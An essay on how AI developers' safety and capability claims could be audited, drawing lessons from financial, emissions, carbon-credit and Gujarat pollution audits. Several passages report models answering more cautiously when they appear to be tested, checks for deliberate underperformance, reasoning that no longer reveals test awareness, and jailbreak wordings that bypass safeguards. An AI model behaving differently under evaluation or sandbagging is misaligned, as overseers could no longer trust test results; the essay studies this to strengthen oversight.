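For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for employers' audits in late 2023 as if they were applying for jobs. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates or were leading internship providers. Students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

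The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. The list included some employers that the researchers already knew had posted audits, so the true rate among similar employers may be lower. But the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants.

The researchers could not show that most employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. The law could therefore cover one employer and not another that uses identical software, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

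Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer has published nothing and outsiders cannot tell whether it uses no such tool, has decided that its tool isn't covered, or is breaking the law.

The audits that employers did publish looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study, Groves and colleagues' *Auditing Work* (2024), said that many tools on the market do worse, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. Withholding a poor result may make legal sense, because the city's fines go up to $1,500 a day for each violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant win a much larger discrimination claim. Groves and colleagues concluded from their 16 interviews that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

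### The comptroller's review

The New York State Comptroller, who audits government bodies, reviewed New York City's first two years of enforcing Local Law 144 and called the enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's consumer and worker protection department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent of those about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

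The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better reviews of published audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding possible violations without waiting for complaints, or to investigate all the potential problems the comptroller had identified.

The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so the department was checking companies that had made some effort to comply. An employer that published nothing faced little risk unless somebody complained, and rejected applicants are unlikely to complain if they never learn that software was involved.

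### Drafting an AI safety audit

The Illinois AI law is closer to the DSA than to the New York law, because the auditor checks a developer against the developer's own framework. The first audits will therefore probably find substantial compliance and recommend better documentation. Legislators could prevent some of this by setting minimum content for frameworks. Where they have not, the auditor should be free to give a negative conclusion if the developer's benchmarks are too weak for anyone else to accept, because the EU's "positive with comments" would be too generous.

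Numerical criteria are better where a good measure exists, but the drafter has to specify how to group the results. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 99 per cent of 10,000 dangerous requests. If 100 of them were about biological weapons, the model could have refused only 70 of those and still reached 99 per cent overall. The law should require separate results for each model and each type of risk, and a count of any tests left out.

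Companies should not be able to avoid an audit by quietly deciding that they are not covered. The Commission designates the platforms that need a DSA audit, so KPMG could report that Temu and XNXX.com had not published theirs by December 2025. Nobody could compile a similar list of New York employers that had not published required audits. In Illinois, outsiders may not know the revenue and computing figures that determine whether the law covers a developer. The state could publish a list of covered developers, and each developer could list the models it left out of the audit and explain why. Google did this for the duties it considered inapplicable.

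An auditor should also send the full report directly to the regulator. Illinois relies on the developer to send the state a redacted copy, and a developer with a bad result might rather pay a fine than send it. Direct filing would prevent the problem in New York of employers paying for audits that nobody else sees, though a developer could still look for a lenient auditor the following year.

The law should specify how an audit proceeds when a regulator is already investigating the developer. It could require the auditor to give a conclusion based on the available evidence and mention the investigation alongside it. Auditors would reasonably want protection from liability if they acted carefully and the regulator later disagreed. That protection seems a reasonable concession to keep audits going at the developers that most need them.

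## Where the analogy fails for claims about model capabilities

Suppose Larkfield's system card for Model G contains three sentences about biology: "We finished the biology test before release", "The model scored 12 per cent" and "The model cannot give serious help to someone making a biological weapon". A customer would probably read them as a single argument, but an auditor needs different evidence for each and may not be able to get enough for the third.

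The first sentence describes what Larkfield's staff did. The auditor can compare the test log with the release date and give reasonable assurance on the result.

The second is a measurement. The auditor can recalculate the score from the log, but the score depends on how Larkfield ran the test. Suppose Model G made one attempt at each of 50 tasks and solved six, scoring 12 per cent. If the testers had allowed ten attempts at each task and counted any success, Larkfield could have reported a much higher score just as honestly. The expected score would have been 72 per cent (1 − 0.88¹⁰) if every attempt at every task had a 12 per cent chance of success.

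Accountants already cope with differences like this. *A case study* (2026), a guide to ISSA 5000 from the accountants' bodies ACCA and CA ANZ, describes an invented manufacturer whose purchased energy caused 1.25 million tonnes of emissions when calculated from local grid averages and 0.20 million when calculated from its own suppliers' figures. An auditor can give an opinion on either number as long as the company names the method. Larkfield would likewise have to fix the model version, the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools and the grading rules before the test.

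The third sentence is a capability claim, a statement about what the model can or cannot do. It covers every way anyone might use Model G, including ways Larkfield's testers never thought of.

### Why "cannot" is hard to audit

Financial auditors can find omissions because the books have to balance. A cement maker's opening stock of fuel plus its purchases must equal the fuel it burned, sold or still has. If it leaves a kiln out of its emissions figures, some fuel is unaccounted for. There is no equivalent total for a model's abilities. If Larkfield never tests whether Model G can help someone culture a dangerous virus, no other figure in the system card will look wrong. An auditor could compare scores on related tests and ask why a model that is excellent at chemistry scores so poorly in biology, but the model might really be poor at biology.

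Results also depend on how hard the testers try. AI researchers call this effort elicitation, and it includes giving the model better instructions, extra tools, more attempts and further training. Britain's AI Security Institute got past the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex in a small fraction of the time that OpenAI's hired attackers had spent on earlier models. An auditor who relied on those attackers' figures alone would have badly overestimated the effort an attacker needs.

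A developer has little commercial reason to try hard on a weapons test, since a high score might delay the release. It has more reason to try hard on a coding benchmark that it advertises. An auditor could compare the staff hours, attempts and tools the developer used for each. A large gap would not prove the weapons score is too low, but the developer ought to explain it.

The tests are also substitutes for the harm itself, because testers cannot let volunteers build a biological weapon to see whether a model helps. They instead use written questions, harmless laboratory tasks that resemble dangerous ones, or trials that compare novices with and without the model. These methods can overstate the risk, since a model might pass a virology exam and still be useless to someone who cannot keep cells alive. They can also understate it, since a model that fails the exam might be good at working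 out why an experiment went wrong.

Unlike a kiln, a model might behave differently because an auditor is watching. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the request appeared to come from an AI lab employee. Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved differently when their software detected an emissions test. Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to do this, but an AI developer may not know that its model's behavior changes.

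Testers have sometimes been able to look for such behaviour in a model's written reasoning. When the evaluation nonprofit METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5, an automated review of the model's reasoning helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming deliberately, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" for confidence that the results were not misleading. Accountants would call those answers management representations, which ACCA and CA ANZ place at the bottom of their hierarchy of evidence. Written reasoning may also be getting less useful. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed that they recognised the person they were talking to, but that this is "no longer visible" in newer ones.

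Claims about model capabilities can also go out of date. A company's cash balance on 31 December is a fact about that date, but people who read that a model cannot do something will assume this is still true when they read it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. Larkfield might connect Model G to a search engine or update it to refuse less often. Even if Larkfield changes nothing, an outsider could write software that lets the model work on a problem for longer.

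Finally, someone has to decide what "serious help" means. Larkfield could define it as raising a novice's chance of completing a laboratory task from 5 to 15 per cent. That would give the auditor something to check, but Larkfield would have to choose 15 rather than 10 or 30 by judgement, because there are no accident statistics from which to derive a better number. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are likewise "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

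### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose testers send 300 requests for help with a weapon to Model G and get nothing useful. By the formula used to set the sample size for access logs, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the model would give useful help on fewer than about 1 per cent of such requests. A model that gave useful help on 1 per cent of them would get through all 300 without doing so only 4.9 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049).

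This holds only if the testers drew 300 separate requests at random from the kind of request the auditor wants to describe. If they instead asked ten questions 30 times each, and the model always handles a given question the same way, they have sampled only ten questions, and the upper limit rises from 1 to 26 per cent.

Even with a proper sample, a low failure rate gives little protection against a persistent user. A model that fails once in every thousand requests has a 74 per cent chance of passing all 300 trials. A user who sends it 2,000 such requests has an 86 per cent chance of at least one success, if the requests are independent. An access control that fails once in a thousand times may be tolerable, but a user might need only one good answer about a weapon.

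A determined expert would not choose requests at random anyway. If one wording in 10,000 reliably gets past the model's safeguards, the 300 trials have a 97 per cent chance of missing it. An expert who finds it, perhaps by adapting a trick that worked on another model, can get past the safeguards every time and share the wording with other people, even if the trials recorded no failures.

The trials also fail to distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge from one that has it and refuses to share it. Larkfield claims that Model G "cannot" help, and to support that claim the testers would need a version of the model that they had trained not to refuse. Without one, they could not rule out that Model G would help a thief who stole it and removed its refusals.

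A better test for this purpose would be to hire specialists, give them good access and record how long they try. An auditor can check a claim like "Six specialists spent 200 hours each and found no way to get useful help" against contracts, timesheets and logs. Such a result would be more informative than 300 refusals, though nobody knows how six specialists compare with the most capable person who might want a weapon.

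### Estimates, forecasts and outside experts

Accountants could fairly reply that they already give opinions on things nobody can observe. Bank auditors examine estimates of how much borrowers will fail to repay. Others report on profit forecasts, emissions that no one has measured directly, and mine valuations that they could not produce themselves. Each of these tasks has its own standard, from which an auditor of capability claims can learn something.

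ISA 540, the international auditing standard on accounting estimates, allows the auditor to test how management made an estimate, develop an independent one, or use evidence from later events. According to ACCA and CA ANZ, ISSA 5000 offers the same three options when a practitioner gives reasonable assurance on sustainability estimates. The practitioner must also consider whether individually reasonable assumptions add up to bias. That check would be useful for AI, because a developer that allows one attempt per task, gives the model few tools and stops after an hour may be able to defend each decision, even though all three lower the model's score.

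An auditor could also make an independent estimate, but it may not be conclusive. The IAASB's *ISAE 3410, Assurance Engagements on Greenhouse Gas Statements* (2012), as published by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants, requires an auditor who uses a range to narrow it until every outcome within it is reasonable. If Model G's six successes came from a random sample of 50 similar tasks, its true success rate could be about 5 to 24 per cent. An auditor would have to run more tasks to tell whether the rate was above a 20 per cent threshold, and a larger sample would not correct for weak elicitation.

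The comparison with banks breaks down because later events don't always show whether a claim about a model's capabilities was right. ISA 540 requires auditors to check how earlier estimates turned out, so they will eventually catch a bank that underestimates its losses every year. Hindsight can work for some AI claims, because users quickly publicise impressive new things a model can do. But someone who got a model's help with a weapon would keep quiet, and a year without an attack might only mean that nobody tried. Developers can still use hindsight for more common failures, for example by comparing the rate of successful jailbreaks before release with the rate afterwards.

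Under ISAE 3400, the standard on prospective financial information, an auditor examining a forecast gives limited assurance on whether the assumptions are a reasonable basis for it, and a separate opinion on whether the company prepared it properly from them. The auditor also warns in the report that actual results are likely to differ. Similarly, ISSA 5000 does not require practitioners to conclude on whether a company will meet its net-zero targets.

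Larkfield could make its claim conditional, such as "Assuming that users cannot retrain the model and have no specialist training, we judge that it gives no serious help." An auditor could then examine whether those assumptions are realistic and whether the judgement follows from the tests. Investors can use a sound forecast even if it later proves wrong, because they expect some forecasts to fail. But a government worried about biological weapons would care far more about whether the claim is true than about whether Larkfield reasoned sensibly.

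Greenhouse gas auditors also deal with gaps in scientific knowledge. ciferi's *Why ISAE 3410 matters*, an unofficial guide, explains that the standard separates scientific uncertainty from estimation uncertainty. Scientific uncertainty includes doubts about emission factors, the numbers that convert a quantity of fuel into a quantity of gas. ISSA 5000 takes the same general approach. Uncertainty does not by itself make a subject unsuitable for assurance, but the company has to disclose it.

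An AI auditor should adopt that rule. But the science behind many emissions figures is much firmer than the science of model capabilities. Completely burning a tonne of methane produces 2.75 tonnes of carbon dioxide, whoever burns it. Some emissions, such as nitrous oxide from farmland, are far harder to estimate, but companies can use methods published by public bodies. No formula converts a model's score of 12 per cent on a biology test into the probability that a novice could make a weapon with its help.

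An auditor who lacks the necessary knowledge can hire an expert. Under ISA 620, the standard on using experts in a financial audit, the auditor evaluates the expert's competence, objectivity, assumptions and methods but keeps sole responsibility for the opinion. ISAE 3410 goes further and requires the partner in charge to know enough about measuring emissions to accept that responsibility.

Relying on outside experts works well for capability claims when the experts have an established method. For example, an accountant can ask a virologist whether a set of questions covers the difficult steps in growing a virus. But if two good virologists disagree about whether the model's answers would help a novice, the accountant has no basis for choosing between them. Hiring a third virologist might produce a majority, but the assurance report should still mention the disagreement.

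### Forest carbon credits

Forest carbon credits show what can happen when auditors check the procedure carefully but the comparison behind it is wrong. A project protects an area of forest and sells credits for the carbon dioxide it keeps out of the air. To calculate the credits, the developer estimates how much forest would have disappeared without the project (the baseline). An independent verifier then checks the project against an approved method.

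If the baseline is a loss of 1,000 hectares and the actual loss is 400, the project gets credit for saving 600. The verifier can confirm the 400 from satellite images and check the arithmetic, but nobody can observe how much forest would have been lost without the project. If that loss would have been 450 hectares, the project saved only 50 and sold twelve times as many credits as it should have.

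Thales West and colleagues tested such baselines in a 2023 paper in *Science*, *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation*. They studied 26 project sites in six countries across Africa, Asia and South America. For each site they built a "synthetic control", a weighted combination of unprotected areas that resembled the site in earlier deforestation and other features. They compared deforestation at the site with deforestation in its control after the project began.

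They found that most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the others had reduced it much less than they claimed. Eighteen projects had published enough information for the researchers to compare their credits with the estimated reductions. Those projects expected to produce up to 89 million credits by 2020, but the researchers estimated that only 5.4 million, or about 6 per cent, corresponded to real reductions in emissions.

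Verra, which runs the main certification programme for these credits, disputed the study, as did some forest researchers. They argued that the control areas were not similar enough to the projects and that the satellite data were unsuitable for some of the forests. These objections are serious because a synthetic control is itself an estimate, but the critics would have to account for a very large gap. Verra has since introduced a method that gives project developers much less choice of baseline.

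In accountants' defence, ISAE 3410 excludes engagements to report on offset projects and "hypothetical 'baseline' information", although an auditor may still have to deal with offsets that a company deducts from its own emissions. The exclusion evidently reflects the difference between counting the tonnes a company emitted and estimating the tonnes it would have emitted.

Whether a model gives "serious help" depends on the same kind of comparison. Suppose 12 per cent of novices complete a laboratory task with Model G and 10 per cent succeed with an ordinary search engine, so Larkfield reports that the model adds two percentage points. If the search-engine group had coaching that a real novice would not get, and only 3 per cent would have succeeded without it, the model adds nine points. An auditor could confirm every figure in the trial and still not notice that the coaching made the model's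 effect look smaller.

The incentives are also similar. The developer of a forest carbon project sells more credits by assuming that the forest was in great danger, and an AI developer makes its model look safer by assuming that dangerous people could do nearly as well without it. Legislators could apply Verra's remedy by having a government laboratory design the comparison group.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research

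In November 2026, METR published a long examination of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, a capability question that a developer could not easily answer about itself. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held around fifteen interviews and studied Anthropic's internal data on computing power, benchmark scores and staff use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

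METR's access had limits. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR worked from records and interviews without asking to try the unreleased models itself. METR disclosed that, midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. An assurance practitioner whose client withdrew access to part of the agreed subject would have to consider qualifying the conclusion or giving none.

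Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They based this partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Progress on that index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that it covered only uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

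METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Its evidence included informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. Brinsa observes that an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run. An auditor should be equally careful with a developer's surveys of its own staff.

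Readers cannot check most of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its highest-level conclusions, though METR could share the conclusions freely. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Brinsa, METR warned that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

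Readers of a financial audit never see the auditor's files either, but they know which accounting rules the company had to follow, and in many countries a regulator inspects samples of the files. There are no agreed criteria for measuring research speed, and METR's estimate changes a great deal with the method. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can tell good evaluators from those that are friendly to the companies they evaluate.

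The report also differs in form from an assurance opinion. METR investigated an open question rather than testing a statement by Anthropic's management against criteria. It gave a best guess with a range, listed ways it could be wrong and said that the team was not unanimous. An auditor's opinion is much shorter and gives a verdict, such as that the developer complied "in all material respects". METR's form suits this subject better because a single verdict would have hidden the difference between 1.3 and 3.

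It is also easier to misquote. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) includes a summary that says Anthropic is developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". That sentence omits both the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

### METR's reviews of the risk reports

METR also examined Anthropic's statements about its own research speed. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up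 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

An ordinary auditor could have compared the two versions and found that the public sentence conveyed more confidence than the private one, without knowing the true speed of Anthropic's research. For many capability claims, the most useful check an accountant can perform may be to compare what the developer tells the public with what it tells its own staff.

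METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but called it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cotra's stronger view in November that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on expectations for future models rather than observations of current ones.

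These statements concern slightly different dates, so they do not strictly contradict one another. But an auditor would have struggled to report whether Anthropic was over the threshold in July, because even informed people with unusually good access could say only that it was plausible.

In February, Anthropic argued in its previous risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with that conclusion, but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. It had also made an error that an accountant would catch, counting one missing answer as a negative answer.

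METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. An auditor can also use evidence from outside the company's report, but would normally give a single conclusion on the company's statement. The standard wording has no obvious place for a finding that the developer is probably right but has not shown it, which may often be the fairest answer to a capability claim. An auditor could convey this by reporting separately on the claim and on the developer's argument.

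METR did not have the same access in all of its reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promises METR "employee-like access" for later work. A reader who sees only "reviewed by METR" would not know what access METR had, so a developer that cites a METR review should also describe the access.

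Cotra concludes from the state of the science that outsiders should put less effort into verifying companies' claims and more into producing new evidence about risk. That seems right for questions such as how fast AI is accelerating research. It is less convincing for promises about tests and release dates. An auditor can verify these now, and a developer might quietly stop keeping them if everyone focused on the harder questions. An auditor can also help investigators confirm that the logs they need are complete.

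### What an auditor can say about a capability claim

An auditor could report on Larkfield's three sentences as follows, assuming that the evidence supports each conclusion.

| Sentence in the system card | What the auditor could write |
|---|---|
| "We finished the biology test before release." | "In our opinion, Larkfield completed the biology test on Model G before its release on 17 November." |
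| "The model scored 12 per cent." | "In our opinion, the version of Model G released on 17 November solved 6 of the 50 listed tasks, with one attempt at each and no internet access." |
| "The model cannot give serious help to someone making a biological weapon." | "In our opinion, Larkfield reached this judgement by its published method and disclosed the main assumptions. We give no conclusion on whether the judgement is correct." |

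The third conclusion requires Larkfield to have published a method specific enough to audit. The method should cover who tries to draw out the model's abilities, for how long and with which version, what the comparison group gets, and what result would count as serious help. If the method is only that senior staff "consider all the evidence", the auditor should decline to give a conclusion on the sentence.

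Larkfield could also replace the sentence with a narrower one, such as "In a trial with 200 novices, those who used Model G completed the laboratory task no more often than those who used a search engine." The auditor can then give an ordinary opinion on what happened in the trial. The new sentence is less reassuring than "cannot", but closer to what Larkfield knows. The trial should be large enough to detect a dangerous increase in the completion rate, which a small trial could easily miss.

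ISSA 5000 requires a separate section in the assurance report for any significant inherent limitations in measuring the subject. A report on a capability claim could use that section to list the abilities nobody tested, note that the model may have behaved differently under test, and state which changes would mean the report was no longer valid. If the auditor followed Brundage and colleagues in letting conclusions lapse, the conclusion on Model G might expire when Larkfield gives the model internet access or an outsider publishes a way to bypass its refusals.

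An auditor can be much firmer in concluding that a model can do something than that it cannot, because a single success proves the capability if other testers can repeat it, whereas failed attempts never rule it out. If a tester gets Model G to correct a novice's mistakes in a dangerous procedure, and independent virologists agree that the correction works and amounts to serious help under Larkfield's own definition, the auditor has enough evidence for an adverse conclusion on the claim that Model G "cannot" give such help.

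## Choosing, paying and supervising the auditor

An auditor who gives an adverse conclusion on one of Larkfield's claims may lose Larkfield as a client. Larkfield chooses the firm, pays it and controls much of what it sees, so even a well-meaning auditor has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors have worked under the same arrangement for more than a century, and accountants and legislators have tried several remedies, with mixed results.

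### What accountants require of themselves

Accountants distinguish independence in fact, which means that nothing sways the auditor's judgement, from independence in appearance, which means that a reasonable and well-informed outsider would agree that nothing does. An auditor whose sister runs Larkfield's testing team might be fair but would still have to step aside, because readers can't check this.

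Independence rules also limit what else the firm can sell to the company it audits. An American firm that audits a listed company cannot keep that company's books, design its financial systems or run its internal audit, because the firm would then be checking its own work. A firm that designed Larkfield's biology test and then gave an opinion on it would have the same conflict. Desai thinks an evaluator's objectivity "deserves scrutiny" if the evaluator helped design the controls it is examining.

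Auditors cannot accept a fee that depends on the result, and the international ethics code discourages them from relying on one client. If a firm gets more than 15 per cent of its fees from one listed audit client for two years running, it must consider having an outside accountant review the audit. If this continues for five years, it normally has to resign. A specialist firm that audited only the six signatories of the White House accord would exceed the 15 per cent threshold, because its largest client would pay at least a sixth (16.7 per cent) of its fees.

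A firm should also refuse work it lacks the skills to do. For audits of listed companies, an experienced person who took no part in the work, called the engagement quality reviewer, must examine the main judgements before the firm issues its report. At Larkfield, this reviewer might ask why the team thought Model D's late cyber test was immaterial. Because the reviewer works for the firm or is paid by it, many countries also have a public body that inspects auditors.

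### Enron and the inspection of auditors

The United States set up its inspection body after the Enron scandal. Enron, an energy trader, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts in partnerships that it kept off its balance sheet. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, long after Andersen's clients had left.

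The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) cites Andersen as proof that a single case of fraud can destroy an auditor, which gives auditors a reason to be careful. But that risk did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts in 2000. Only four very large accounting firms remain, and a regulator would probably hesitate to do anything that might close one.

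Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the other services an auditor can sell to a listed client and made a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, responsible for hiring the auditor. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the largest audit firms every year and others at least every three years, and publishes reports on its findings. Congress did not require companies to change audit firms periodically, though three former heads of the SEC testified in favour of doing so, and companies still pay their own auditors.

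The table gives the share of inspected audits in which the PCAOB found that the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion. The figures come from Ho and Flook (2026), *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
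| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

More than twenty years after Enron, inspectors still found that two of the six largest audit firms lacked enough evidence in about a third of the audits inspected. Auditors of brokerage firms did worse. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports faults in 66 per cent of inspected audits in 2025. These rates probably overstate the problem, because inspectors choose most audits for their risk. The PCAOB's report on KPMG (2026) also notes that a deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong.

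The Big Four's sudden improvement is harder to interpret. EY told Ho and Flook that its result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, is sceptical in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). He estimates that the earlier trend would have produced a combined rate of 14 to 17 per cent in 2025, and that there was only a 1 in 14,000 chance that luck explained the fall from 20 to 8 per cent.

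Kramer suspects that the PCAOB's board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings. The SEC had recently replaced all but one of the board's members and cut the PCAOB's budget. The four firms' reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas a year earlier all four had the same date. He admits this is speculation about a confidential process, and his calculation can't rule out a change in which audits the inspectors picked. Unlike the PCAOB, audit regulators around the world recorded a slight increase in findings in their 2025 survey, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

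Inspection seems worthwhile, since every firm in the table improved while inspectors were publishing its failures. But readers can trust an improvement only if they trust the inspector, and a government can quite easily weaken an inspector by replacing its board. No comparable body yet inspects auditors of AI safety commitments. Legislators who create one should give it a secure budget and let it publish findings that no auditor or minister can remove.

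### The Gujarat experiment

None of these rules changes who pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when a regulator changes who pays pollution auditors.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor to visit three times a year, measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. On paper, the scheme had several safeguards. Auditors needed a certificate, renewed every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for a false report.

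The scheme still worked badly. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently didn't take all the measurements. The regulator assumed the reports were unreliable and gave them little more than a formal review.

The researchers studied all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 into a new system and left 240 in the old one as a control group. The new system had four parts:

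- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These colleges did not audit plants of this class, so they were not competing with the auditors they checked.
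- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

At the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at some of the control plants. Auditors there had reported 7 per cent of plants above the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would look compliant without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 85 per cent of readings within the limits, while the colleges found 56 per cent.

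The new system cut that gap of 29 percentage points by 23 points, or about 80 per cent. Some firms worked in both groups and reported more violations at the plants where the pool paid them, so the improvement was not just a result of better auditors joining the new system. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system still put 39 per cent of their particle readings just below the limit, while the colleges found only 14 per cent there.

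Plants in the new system also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28 per cent reduction. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut the most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The average effect also depends on a few very dirty control plants, and it falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme 1 per cent of readings are capped.

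The researchers introduced the first three parts together, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they did not test it separately. The new system also did not address plants that avoided the audit, and about 30 per cent of plants in both groups filed no report in a typical year. Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials choose who audits a plant.

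### What an AI audit scheme could copy

A central pool would be the easiest part to copy. A state could charge each large developer a levy and use the money to pay auditors a fixed fee. The fee would have to cover the cost of reading every test log, or auditors would be tempted to read only a few. Developers would probably object to the levy, but they would have to pay for an audit even without it.

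Repeat checks would also work, but it would be better to repeat part of every audit than to choose developers at random. If an inspector had a 20 per cent chance of checking each of six developers every year, a given developer would have a one in three chance of going unchecked for five years (0.8⁵ is 0.33). At Larkfield, the inspector could open four of the 21 test logs at random and all the logs for its most dangerous model. Repeat checks suit AI better than plant emissions, which change from day to day, because a second team can rerun a test on a saved copy of exactly the same model.

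Random assignment would be much harder. In Gujarat, at least 34 audit firms took part each year. Perhaps three or four firms could audit a frontier developer competently, and if two of them already consult for Larkfield, only one or two are left to choose from. Larkfield might also object, with some reason, to a firm that had just spent six months working inside its main competitor.

A regulator could get most of the benefit by appointing an auditor from a short list for a non-renewable term of, say, three years. Larkfield could object to a conflict of interest but could not dismiss the auditor for an unwelcome report, and the auditor could not win another term by pleasing Larkfield. The auditor might still hope for consulting work from Larkfield afterwards, so the regulator should also ban such work for a few years after the term ends.

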